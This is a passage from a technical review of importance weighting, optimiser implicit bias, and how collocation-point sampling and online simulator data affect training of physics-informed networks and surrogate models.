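Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found that the effect of the weights also fades in deep networks. They trained a convolutional network for 1,000 epochs to tell cats from dogs in CIFAR-10, with class weights from 256:1 to 1:256. The weights strongly affected the predictions early on, but by the end they had no clear relation to the share of test images that the network called dogs. On average, 82% of the differently weighted models agreed on a test image, compared with 78% of models that differed only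 in their random seed. This comparison favours the weighted models a little, because each was a majority vote over nine seeds.

The effect of the weights took far longer to fade than training normally lasts. BERT, a language model that developers usually fine-tune for three or four epochs, needed more than 100 before its predictions stabilised under the most extreme weights. Weights can therefore matter a great deal in practice, depending on when training stops.

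A penalty on the squared size of the parameters also restored some of the effect of the weights, as Byrd and Lipton expected, because it stops the parameters from growing without limit. Dropout does not stop that growth and did not restore any of the effect. Networks with batch normalisation, which rescales activations, kept some of the effect, for reasons that are less clear.

Removing examples of one class did shift the final predictions towards the other class, and weighting the loss to compensate did not undo this. A likely reason is that removing examples can remove the ones nearest the boundary, whereas weighting keeps every example.

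*Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) bounds how far a linear classifier is from the largest-margin direction after t steps. For any fixed weights, the bound is proportional to 1/log t, so halving it requires squaring the number of steps. The weights change only the constant factor, which is smaller when they emphasise the examples nearest the boundary. Weights can therefore speed up convergence without changing the limit.

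The limit does depend on the weights if the data are not separable, because the classifier must then make some errors and the weights determine which errors add most to the loss. Separable here means that the model can separate the training set, even if the true classes overlap. When Byrd and Lipton flipped 5% of the labels, the network still fitted the finite sample and the weights still had little effect. If noisy labels were drawn afresh at every step, no network could fit them all, so the argument of Xu and colleagues implies that the weights would keep their effect.

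In regression with squared loss, example weights do not change where training ends if a linear model can fit every label. They only rescale each example's gradient, so the smallest-norm argument of the first section still holds. In the two-dimensional example, a weight of 10 on the input (1, 1) changes only how fast training reaches (1/2, 1/2).

*Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) proves this for linear models, even if the weights change during training, provided the training error goes to zero. The result covers methods that keep raising the weight of whichever group has the highest loss. The paper also proves that the difference between the weighted and unweighted networks' predictions goes to zero as the networks get wider. Explicit regularisation helps only if it is strong enough to lower training performance significantly.

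### Optimisers that discard the size of the gradient

All these results assume that each step is proportional to the gradient. SignSGD keeps only the signs of the gradient's components, and normalised SGD rescales every gradient to the same length. With one example per step, multiplying the gradient by a positive importance weight therefore does not change the step in either method. Drawing an example more often still adds more steps in its direction, so the weights cannot correct for the sampling.

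*The Implicit Bias of Steepest Descent with Mini-batch Stochastic Gradient* shows that this can change the solution that training converges to. On the special dataset described in the first section, normalised SGD with one example per batch weights each class by its number of examples, as SignSGD does. The size of the inputs doesn't affect this limit, whereas the largest-margin solution depends on their size and not on their number.

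SignSGD can fail to separate the classes at all, rather than just finding a different boundary. Suppose one class contains the input (1, −ε) and the other contains (ε, −1), for any ε between 0 and 1. The two inputs are separable, but their corresponding coordinates have the same signs, so the examples push the parameters in opposite directions. SignSGD with single examples and no momentum, started from zero, never classifies both correctly, whatever the learning rates.

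Momentum helps because it averages gradients over many minibatches before the optimiser takes their signs or rescales them. If the momentum is strong enough, the limit is close to the full-batch one. With ten minibatches per epoch, the proof requires a decay rate above about 0.999, but in simulations 0.99 was enough and 0.5 was not.

With variance reduction, SGD reaches exactly the same limit as full-batch gradient descent, whatever the batch size. The method computes the full gradient at the start of each epoch and uses it to correct each minibatch gradient for that minibatch's deviation from the average. Its guaranteed convergence is slower than with momentum alone. These theorems cover linear classifiers on separable data, but a two-layer network trained on 1,000 handwritten digits showed qualitatively similar behaviour.

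## Training on points drawn from a simulator or from an equation's domain

For many scientific problems, a program can produce as many training points as the computing budget allows, whereas photographs and web text are in limited supply. In one setting, a network represents the solution of a differential equation and is trained to satisfy the equation at chosen points of the domain, called collocation points. In the other, a network learns to imitate a slow simulator, which produces inputs and correct outputs while the network trains. In both settings, researchers can reuse a fixed set of points or draw fresh ones, and they can choose the sampling density.

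Networks trained on collocation points are called physics-informed neural networks. Suppose the equation is u″(x) = s(x) for a known function s. If u is the network's output, the residual r(x) = u″(x) − s(x) measures how far u is from satisfying the equation at x. The loss is the average of r² over the collocation points, usually with extra terms for the boundary conditions. Training doesn't require knowing the solution in advance, because the correct residual is zero everywhere.

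### Exact labels and the hidden penalty

Labels in both settings usually lack the kind of noise that kept SGD moving in the networks of Arditi and colleagues. The target for a residual is exactly zero, and a deterministic simulator always returns the same output for the same input.

The gradient at one collocation point is 2r∇r, where r is the residual and ∇r is its gradient with respect to the weights. The trace of the gradient covariance, tr Σ, is therefore at most 4 times the average of r²‖∇r‖². If training makes the residual ten times smaller everywhere without changing ∇r much, tr Σ becomes about a hundred times smaller, even if every step uses fresh points. With noisy labels and fresh points, tr Σ would instead level off at a positive value.

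The hidden penalty still doesn't become negligible next to the loss, because the loss shrinks with r² too. Near a solution, where the average gradient is small, SGD's average one-step loss is approximately the average of

r(x)² · (1 + (η/B)‖∇r(x)‖²)

The penalty thus makes points count slightly more where the residual is sensitive to the network's weights. With a learning rate of 0.001, 2,000 points per step and ‖∇r‖² = 10,000, the increase is 0.5%. The penalty is zero for any weights that make the residual zero everywhere. SGD noise can therefore affect which exact solution training reaches only while training is still approaching one, much as it did in the diagonal networks of Pesme and colleagues.

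A network that is too small to satisfy the equation exactly keeps some residual, which sustains the noise as noisy labels would. The formula also describes plain SGD, whereas most of the experiments below use Adam or optimisers that estimate curvature. Beneventano showed that for independent fresh draws, the covariance term does not appear in SGD's average path at this order. SGD noise is therefore an unlikely source of large gains here. Coverage, or how thoroughly the training points fill the domain, is a more obvious candidate.

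### How a fixed set of collocation points fails

Exact labels don't prevent overfitting, because a network can still do anything between the points. Suppose the equation is u′ = 0 on the interval from 0 to 1, with u(0) = 0, so that the solution is zero. Let the collocation points be 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. The function

u(x) = (1 − cos 20πx) / (20π)

has the derivative sin 20πx, which is zero at all eleven points. Its training loss is zero and its population loss is 1/2. One new point at 0.125 would have a residual of 1, so redrawing the points would expose the error at once.

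A fixed set of training points therefore has to be fine enough for the fastest variation the network can produce. Wang and Lai (2023), in *Multi-stage Neural Networks*, estimate that this takes about 3π (nine to ten) points per period in each direction. The estimate comes from fitting 300 noise-free samples of a rapidly varying function. An ordinary network could not fit them, because networks learn slow variation first. Multiplying the first layer's weights by a suitable factor and giving that layer a sine activation solved this, but neither change was enough alone. When the factor was too large, the network matched the samples almost perfectly but was badly wrong between them.

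Wang and Lai then solved an equation whose solution is a small wave with six periods in each of two directions:

u_xx + u_yy = −sin(6πx) sin(6πy)

Their rule gives (3π · 6)², or roughly 3,200 points, and they put the critical number at about 3,100. With fewer fixed points, the predictions deviated strongly from the exact solution under both Adam and L-BFGS, an optimiser that estimates curvature from past steps. The error dropped sharply at the critical number, and adding more points helped only a little. Adam reached the best accuracy when the points were redrawn every few steps, even with sets smaller than the critical number. The error bars came from five runs with different starting weights.

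Redrawing a set of 1,000 points four times gives 5,000 locations, so better coverage could explain the gain. Minibatch noise could also explain it, because the redrawn runs had such noise and the fixed runs, which used all their points at every step, did not. The fixed sets began to work at about the number of points that a counting argument predicts, which favours coverage as the explanation.

### When redrawing rescues the optimiser

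In *Adaptive Self-supervision Algorithms for Physics-informed Neural Networks*, Subramanian, Kirby and colleagues (2022) found a failure that a shortage of points doesn't fully explain. They solved a diffusion equation on a unit square, with a bump-shaped source that was either wide (standard deviation 0.1) or narrow (0.01). They compared three methods, tuning the settings for each. The first kept 1,000 points fixed, the second redrew them uniformly whenever L-BFGS stalled, and the third redrew them so that they were concentrated where the loss changed steeply across the domain. The table gives the relative error of the solution.

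| Source | Fixed points | Redrawn uniformly | Redrawn adaptively |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide | 53% | 1.6% | 1.8% |
| Narrow | 71% | 48% | 4.1% |

About 126 of 1,000 uniform points fall within two standard deviations of the centre of the wide bump, but only about one falls that close to the centre of the narrow bump. With 1,000 points, uniform redrawing was enough for the wide bump, but the narrow one needed a different density. With 2,000 points, uniform redrawing also worked for the narrow bump, with an error of 6.7%, compared with 4.4% for adaptive placement.

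Using more fixed points did not reliably reduce the error. On the wide source, the error was 2.7% with 2,000 fixed points and 54% with 8,000, whereas redrawing 500 points gave 2.5%. Subramanian and colleagues found that L-BFGS often failed to find a direction that lowered the loss. Redrawing the points changes the loss, so a stuck optimiser can move again. In these runs, redrawing probably helped more by aiding optimisation than by preventing overfitting.

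Redrawing the training points too often can harm quasi-Newton optimisers such as L-BFGS, which estimate curvature by dividing the change in the gradient by the length of the step. Suppose the true curvature is 2 and a step of 0.01 changes the gradient by 0.02, so the estimate is correct. If new points shift the gradient by another 0.05 between the two measurements, the estimate becomes 7, and if they shift it by −0.05, it becomes −3. The optimiser carries these errors into later steps.

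Ganeshram, Duruisseaux and Anandkumar (2026), in *Self-Similar Singularity of the Euler Equations on ℝ³*, had to balance these effects in a problem that needs extreme accuracy. They looked for the shape of a fluid flow without viscosity that becomes infinitely intense in finite time. Adam typically brought the mean squared residual to about 10⁻⁴, a curvature-aware optimiser that needs little computation to 10⁻⁶, and SS-Broyden, which needs more, to 10⁻¹⁰. They redrew points periodically to avoid overfitting a fixed set, but less often during the SS-Broyden stage, because its curvature estimate relies on past steps. They also found that large sets of points were important for accuracy across the domain. Their final check used 100 million independently drawn points, which can reveal errors between the training points that the training loss would miss.

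### Placing points where the equation fails

Residual-based adaptive sampling chooses the density from the network's own errors. At intervals, the program computes the residual at many candidate points and draws new collocation points mainly from where it is large. A common rule draws each candidate with a probability proportional to

|r(x)|ᵏ / (average of |r|ᵏ) + c

The constant c keeps some points in every part of the domain. If k = c = 1 and the residual is 10 in a tenth of the domain and 1 elsewhere, that tenth gets 31% of the points.

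This differs from importance sampling because the usual method does not weight the points to correct for how they were sampled. The loss therefore changes, and the difficult tenth's share of it rises from 92% to 98%. If the network can satisfy the equation everywhere, the same solutions have zero loss under any density that covers the domain, so the density affects only how training reaches them. If it cannot, the density also affects where the remaining error is.

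In *Investigating Guiding Information for Adaptive Collocation Point Sampling in PINNs*, Florido, Wang and colleagues (2024) compared this method with fixed points on Burgers' equation, in which a smooth wave steepens into a sharp front. The fixed points were either random or a Hammersley set, which fills the domain more evenly. They averaged the results of at least 20 runs per case. The table gives relative errors for a fairly smooth front.

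| Points | Fixed, random | Fixed, Hammersley | Adaptive, by residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.31% | 0.039% | 0.015% |
| 2,000 | 0.020% | 0.009% | 0.010% |

Adaptive placement did best with few points, but the fixed Hammersley set was just as good with enough of them. How many were enough depended on the problem. For the Allen–Cahn equation, which describes how two phases of a material separate, adaptive placement was clearly better with 500 points but made little difference with 1,000 or more. For Burgers' equation with a much sharper front, even 4,000 points were too few for a fixed set, which left an error of at least 38%. Placing points according to the residual's mixed derivative in space and time reduced the error to 3.7%.

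The two fixed sets give unusually clear evidence about the effect of coverage, because both had 1,000 points and neither involved redrawing or minibatch noise. Spreading the points more evenly cut the error to about an eighth.

Florido and colleagues saw no overfitting, even with fixed points. This need not contradict Wang and Lai, whose network had enlarged first-layer weights that made rapid variation easy to produce. An ordinary network's tendency towards slow variation may have kept it smooth between the points. However, halving the set of random fixed points raised the error about fifteenfold.

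The comparison with adaptive placement is harder to interpret because the optimiser schedules also differed. Between redraws, the adaptive runs divided their steps equally between Adam and L-BFGS, while the fixed runs used L-BFGS for most of their training. Florido and colleagues suggest that this may be why the Hammersley set performed better in some cases. They also had no run that redrew points uniformly, so their results don't separate the effect of redrawing points from the effect of the density they were drawn from.

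### Networks that learn from a running simulator

A network that imitates a simulator is called a surrogate. Researchers usually run the simulator in advance, store its output and train on it for many passes, so storage limits the size of the dataset. In online training, many copies of the simulator run alongside the training program and send it their results directly, so each result can be used once and discarded.

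Meyer, Schouler and colleagues (2023), in *Training Deep Surrogate Models with Large Scale Online Learning*, compared the two methods on four architectures, using the same number of minibatches for both. They found that online training improved accuracy by 68%, 16% and 7% for three of them, and not at all for the fourth. The errors they tabulate imply slightly different figures:

| Network and simulated system | Distinct samples, fixed | Distinct samples, online | Error, fixed | Error, online | Change |
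|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, heat flow | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 2.46 | 0.766 | −69% |
| Fourier neural operator, fluid flow | 1,000 | 500,000 | 0.0876 | 0.0739 | −16% |
| Message-passing network, advection and diffusion | 2,048 | over 400,000 | 7.64 | 7.18 | −6% |
| U-Net, fluid flow | 1,000 | 500,000 | 0.1455 | 0.1463 | +1% |

A sample is one time step for heat flow and a whole simulated trajectory for the others. The two fluid-flow runs each processed 328 GB of data online, compared with a third of a gigabyte for their fixed datasets.

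Both fluid-flow networks trained on 500 times as many distinct trajectories, but only one improved. The U-Net's online runs were unstable and varied strongly from one to another, which suggests that optimisation limited its accuracy more than a shortage of data did.

These comparisons resemble the paired image experiments of Nakkiran and colleagues, because both arms used minibatches of the same size. The noise was also similar at the start, since the factor (N − B)/(N − 1) is 0.98 with 20 trajectories per minibatch and 1,000 in the fixed dataset, against 1 for fresh samples. The arms differed mainly in the number of distinct samples.

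A larger test had a similar result. In *High Throughput Training of Deep Surrogates from Large Ensemble Runs*, Meyer, Schouler and colleagues (2023) trained a network with 514 million parameters to predict heat flow on a grid of a million points. One run made 100 passes over a fixed set of 25,000 samples (100 GB). The other, trained online, used 2 million distinct samples (8 TB) and the same number of minibatches. The mean squared error on new simulations was 25.1 for the fixed run and 13.2 for the online run, so the bootstrap error was 47% of the fixed run's test error.

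Nakkiran and colleagues found much smaller gaps in soft error after about as many passes. But they stopped training once a network had nearly fitted its images, whereas the heat-flow run continued for all 100 passes, by which time its training loss was still falling and its validation loss was not. Exact labels may also widen the gap, because a network with fresh samples and no label noise can keep reducing its squared error. An image classifier soon reaches an error floor because some pictures are ambiguous.

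Online training was also faster, taking about 2 hours instead of 24.5, because the fixed run spent much of its time reading from disk. With the simulations included, online training cost about 30% more.

### The memory buffer

A simulator produces time steps in sequence, so a minibatch taken straight from its output stream may consist of nearly identical samples. Only some of the simulations can run at once, so the stream at any moment also covers only a few parameter settings.

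Correlated samples make a minibatch noisier. If any two of its B gradients have correlation c, the variance of their average is

(tr Σ / B) · (1 + (B − 1)c)

For B = 10 and c = 0.9, this is 0.91 tr Σ, compared with 0.1 tr Σ for independent samples, so a batch of ten is almost as noisy as a single sample. The stream also drifts as old simulations end and new ones start, so the network can lose accuracy on the earlier ones, an effect called catastrophic forgetting.

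A memory buffer reduces both problems by holding many samples and drawing minibatches from them at random. Meyer, Ribes and Raffin (2022), in *Simulation-Based Parallel Training*, tested an early version on the Lorenz system, three equations with chaotic solutions. When they ran simulations in order of increasing parameter value and trained directly on the output, the minibatches were visibly biased. With random parameter values and a buffer, the network matched one trained for 100 passes on a stored dataset of 100 trajectories.

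The heat-flow study compared three buffers on the same 25,000 samples, with a stored dataset read once in random order as the reference:

| Source of minibatches | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Stored dataset, one pass | 83.1 |
| Queue, samples used in order of arrival | 391 |
| Random choice, each sample deleted after use | 135 |
| Reservoir, samples kept after use | 80.3 |

The reservoir marks each sample as seen once a minibatch has included it. When new data arrive and the buffer is full, the program deletes a random seen sample, so it never discards an unused one. It draws minibatches uniformly from all samples in the buffer, seen or not, so the graphics processors can keep working when the simulators fall behind. The simulators have to wait if the buffer fills with unseen samples. Training starts only after the buffer holds a minimum number of samples, since otherwise the earliest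 time steps would dominate the first minibatches.

These results don't isolate the effect of sample order. The reservoir used most samples about twice and so took more steps than the other methods. On four processors it took six times as many steps as on one, which probably explains why its error fell to 65.0 while the single pass over stored data got worse. But the queue and the stored-data run both used every sample once, and the queue's error was almost five times as high. The added gradient noise and drift from correlated samples raised the error here, though independent noise might have a different effect.

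### Choosing which simulations to run

When simulations run during training, the program can choose the next ones according to how difficult earlier samples were for the network. *Learning Where to Simulate* (Cesar, Dymchenko and colleagues, 2026) trains a small diffusion model for this purpose. Each time the network trains on a sample, the program records the simulation's parameters and a measure of difficulty, such as the loss. The diffusion model learns which parameters go with which difficulty, then proposes parameters for new simulations that should be harder than average. A fixed share of simulations still uses uniformly random parameters.

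The records overrepresent whatever the program simulated before, so a diffusion model trained on them directly would keep proposing the same regions. To prevent this, Cesar and colleagues apply an importance weight to each record's loss, equal to the ratio of the uniform density to the density of the records. They estimate this ratio with a classifier trained to distinguish recorded parameters from uniformly sampled ones.

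They compared the method with uniform sampling and other methods on three two-dimensional systems with up to 308 parameters, giving every method the same number of simulations and surrogate updates. The 99th-percentile error fell by a factor of up to 1.93 and the worst error by up to 2.13, while the average error changed by factors between 0.84 and 1.12. Changing the density thus improved accuracy on the hard cases but not consistently on average, as one would expect when the same number of simulations is concentrated in a different part of the parameter space. The method added about 0.2% to the training time, with the diffusion model running on a separate processor.

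### Separating coverage, noise and density

Redrawing points raises the number of distinct points and makes the gradient vary from step to step, and adaptive placement also shifts the density. The following five runs would separate these effects for an equation with a known solution. All five use the same network and the same number of steps. They use a first-order optimiser such as Adam because redrawing can corrupt curvature estimates. Each run needs its own tuned learning rate and several random seeds.

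| Run | Points per step | Where the points come from | What changes from the run above |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10,000 | All of a fixed set of 10,000 | |
| B | 1,000 | Random part of the same set | SGD noise |
| C | 1,000 | Fresh uniform draws | Number of distinct points |
| D | 1,000 | Fresh adaptive draws with importance weights | Size and direction of the noise |
| E | 1,000 | The same adaptive draws without weights | The loss |

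At the same weights, the variance of the gradient noise in run B is (N − B)/(N − 1), or 90%, of that in run C, so the two runs differ almost entirely in coverage. Run A needs ten times as much computation per step, which matters for choosing a method but not for finding the cause.

Existing studies cover parts of this design. Wang and Lai replaced a fixed set used in full with fresh draws, which changes noise and coverage together. Subramanian and colleagues also tested unweighted adaptive draws, so they could separate the effect of the density from that of redrawing, but their redraws also restarted a stalled optimiser. Florido and colleagues went straight from fixed sets to unweighted adaptive draws. The online surrogate experiments come close to comparing B with C and give the best evidence that coverage can matter on its own. Cesar and colleagues compared uniform with adaptive draws at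 equal numbers of simulations, which resembles comparing C with E.

None of these comparisons matches A against B, which tests noise alone. Geiping and colleagues ran that kind of test for image classifiers, but an equation would allow a more precise one, because its exact labels remove one source of noise and its known solution lets the error be measured exactly.

In the Lorenz experiments, one stored dataset had 100 trajectories of 2,000 steps, and another had only every hundredth step of 10,000 trajectories. Both contained 200,000 samples, and the network made 100 passes over each. It overfitted only the second dataset, where its validation loss was almost ten times its training loss. Unless skipping steps also changed the prediction task, the number of distinct samples is a poor measure of coverage, and an experiment with a simulator would have to vary the number of trajectories and the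 spacing of their time steps separately.
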